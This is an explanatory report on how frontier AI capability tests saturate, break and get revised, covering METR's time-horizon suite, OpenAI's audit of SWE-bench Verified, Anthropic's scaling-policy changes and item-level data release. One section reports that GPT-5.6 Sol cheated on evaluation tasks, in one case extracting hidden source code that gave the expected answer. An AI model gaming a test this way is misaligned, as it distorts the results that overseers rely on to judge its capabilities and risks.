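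The results had become this sensitive because the suite had too few long tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. With so little evidence from long tasks, better results on easy tasks could lower a model's horizon. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures had flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so it fell to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

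METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, outside researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for using horizons as pass marks, because a verdict on one model depends on that model's horizon and not on the trend.

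*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a developer that set a warning level at a tenth of its pass mark would get more or less warning depending on where the pass mark was.

### Three results for one model

The suite's limits mattered most in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

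| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, using evidence from outside its own suite, that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

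METR published its next measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Open-ended tasks like this cover more of what AI researchers do, but people have to mark them, so the scores may be harder for other testers to reproduce.

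### Retiring a test

Some tests have too many faults to be worth repairing. OpenAI has withdrawn its support for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Both measure coding ability rather than dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found faults that dangerous-capability tests could also have.

OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so no standard adjustment could correct a published score.

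The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. In a dangerous-capability test, faults on that scale could keep even a model that solved every problem below a pass mark of 85 per cent. The developer would then see scores level off below the mark and might conclude that its models had stopped improving.

If a developer retires a dangerous-capability test, the threshold still applies, so it needs other evidence that its models are below it.

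### When a test can no longer rule out a danger

When models saturate a test that a developer used to rule out a danger, the developer can look for a harder test, rely on a different kind of evidence, or add safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic added precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. For automated AI research, it came to rely on how fast its own models were improving.

The threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had seen from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have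 met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But they show that this threshold has become much less like an ordinary pass mark, because there may be no particular model to test.

METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining the pace of its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

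The interval extends well above and below two, so the measurement alone can't show whether the pace has doubled. The wording of the threshold also matters, because METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If that is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other changes account for the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors).

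Anthropic's decision was cautious in that the company did not wait for a model that clearly met the threshold. A company can measure an acceleration of AI progress only after it has begun. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately and might miss one in future.

### Changing the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

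Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of any goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Outsiders can check the result against the original wording, although Anthropic itself decided that it had succeeded.

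There is a good case for letting developers change their frameworks. The first ones date from 2023, when nobody knew which tests would still be useful three years later. A company that could never correct a badly worded threshold might spend heavily on a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one. It might also respond by making only vague promises. If a careful company paused while its rivals carried on, the most capable models might come from developers that took fewer precautions.

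Critics can reply that such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. If a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it nears a threshold, the framework is a poor guide to what the developer will do. Anthropic is open to this criticism again, because UA.News reports that it was considering another update to its policy while warning that it might soon reach the AI research threshold. The update's stated purpose was to preserve human control over the development of the most capable models, so the update could make the policy stricter.

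The case for flexibility is much stronger for tests than for the safeguards that depend on them. A saturated test gives a developer a reason to find better evidence, but no reason to relax the protections that a high score would have triggered. The argument about competitors may justify dropping a promise to pause, but it doesn't depend on how well the tests work.

Developers can make it easier to tell whether a revision fixes a flawed test or lowers the standard. They can set the new pass mark before they test the model it will apply to, run older models on both versions and publish all the scores. METR published GPT-5's time horizon under both versions, so readers could see that version 1.1 had raised it by 55 per cent. If a developer published only the new figure for a new model, readers could not tell how much of a change came from the model and how much from the test.

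### How often to review a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years. METR's suite was nearly saturated within about a month of version 1.1's release, and METR published its next update less than ten months after that release. At that rate, a suite would go through about six versions in the five years ISO allows between reviews.

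The EU's AI Act sets out the risks to assess but not the tests to use, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues note in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office must also encourage reviews of the Code of Practice, particularly as formal standards emerge. Developers can therefore replace a saturated benchmark without waiting for anyone to amend the law, but two developers can choose different replacements or set different pass marks on the same one.

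A formal standard could reduce this risk by specifying how to revise the suite without specifying the questions themselves. It could require testers to audit items at set intervals, link each new version to the last and explain any change to a pass mark. Developers who share a suite also need to switch versions at the same time, which is easier if they have given one body the power to decide. Without such a body, each developer has a reason to stay on whichever version makes its model look safer, much as computer makers kept quoting their higher scores from SPEC's 1989 suite.

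### Old questions and new ones

Using the same test each year lets people compare new models with earlier ones, but the questions are more likely to leak the longer the test is in use. A new test avoids that problem but makes the comparison impossible. Testers can compromise by replacing some of the questions each time, as in the linking example, although every question they drop makes the link less precise.

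They can also reword old questions. Emmerson and colleagues did this with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks on subjects such as weapons and cyber attack. They changed the wording or framing, or placed the request inside a simulated work setting, and left the original versions out of the final scores in case models had memorised them. In a blind check of a sample, 83 per cent of the altered items still tested the same harm as the originals. Because the rest did not, a change in score could come from the rewriting as well as from the model.

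### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping questions secret protects a test for longer, but it also hides mistakes. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones, most models' time horizons changed little, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. The model could have trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic said it had not, and simple checks by METR found no sign that it had memorised the ones behind most of the drop. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at that type of task, and that a few tasks can change the result a lot.

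Keeping tasks secret may also protect a suite less than it seems to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Each task's topic was public, so a developer could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

METR publishes data on its tasks, and outsiders have found problems in it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's time estimates for the contributor's own task were 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. Few other people would have known that the estimates were in the wrong order.

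The proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) would make this kind of checking routine. Testers would publish each question, the test conditions, and every model's answer and score, instead of only an overall result. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 questions.

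Data like these can reveal faulty questions. Models that do well on the rest of the test should answer a good question correctly more often than models that do badly. If the opposite happens, the question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. The researchers found such questions in MMLU, the large collection of exam questions, and some weak ones in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, even though experts had reviewed it. They also warn that difficulty figures for the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because different sets of models took them. Linking two versions of a test therefore requires some models or questions in common.

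The data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One benchmark was meant to test simple deduction with questions such as which animal a wolf named Emily is afraid of. Its 1,000 questions fell into three groups according to which models got them right, and these groups largely corresponded to different correct answers. The answer was nearly always "wolf" in one group and always "sheep" in another, so models' scores depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

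One objection to publishing questions is that models can then train on them. The researchers reply that developers could use the published lists to filter the questions out of their training data, and outsiders could check whether they had. Test makers could also withhold some questions, limit access to approved people or publish everything after a delay.

These replies work less well for biological weapons. Delaying publication can protect a test until its makers replace it, but a correct answer about growing a dangerous virus is still dangerous years later. Test makers could instead publish a grid showing which models answered which numbered questions correctly, without the questions or answers. Outsiders could use it to find saturated questions, spot suspicious ones and check the link between two versions of a test. In the animal puzzles, a grid would have shown the three groups but not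 the reason for them, so a few approved reviewers would still need to read the questions.

The same conflict arises when a developer replaces benchmarks with evidence from inside the company. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report on its research most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.
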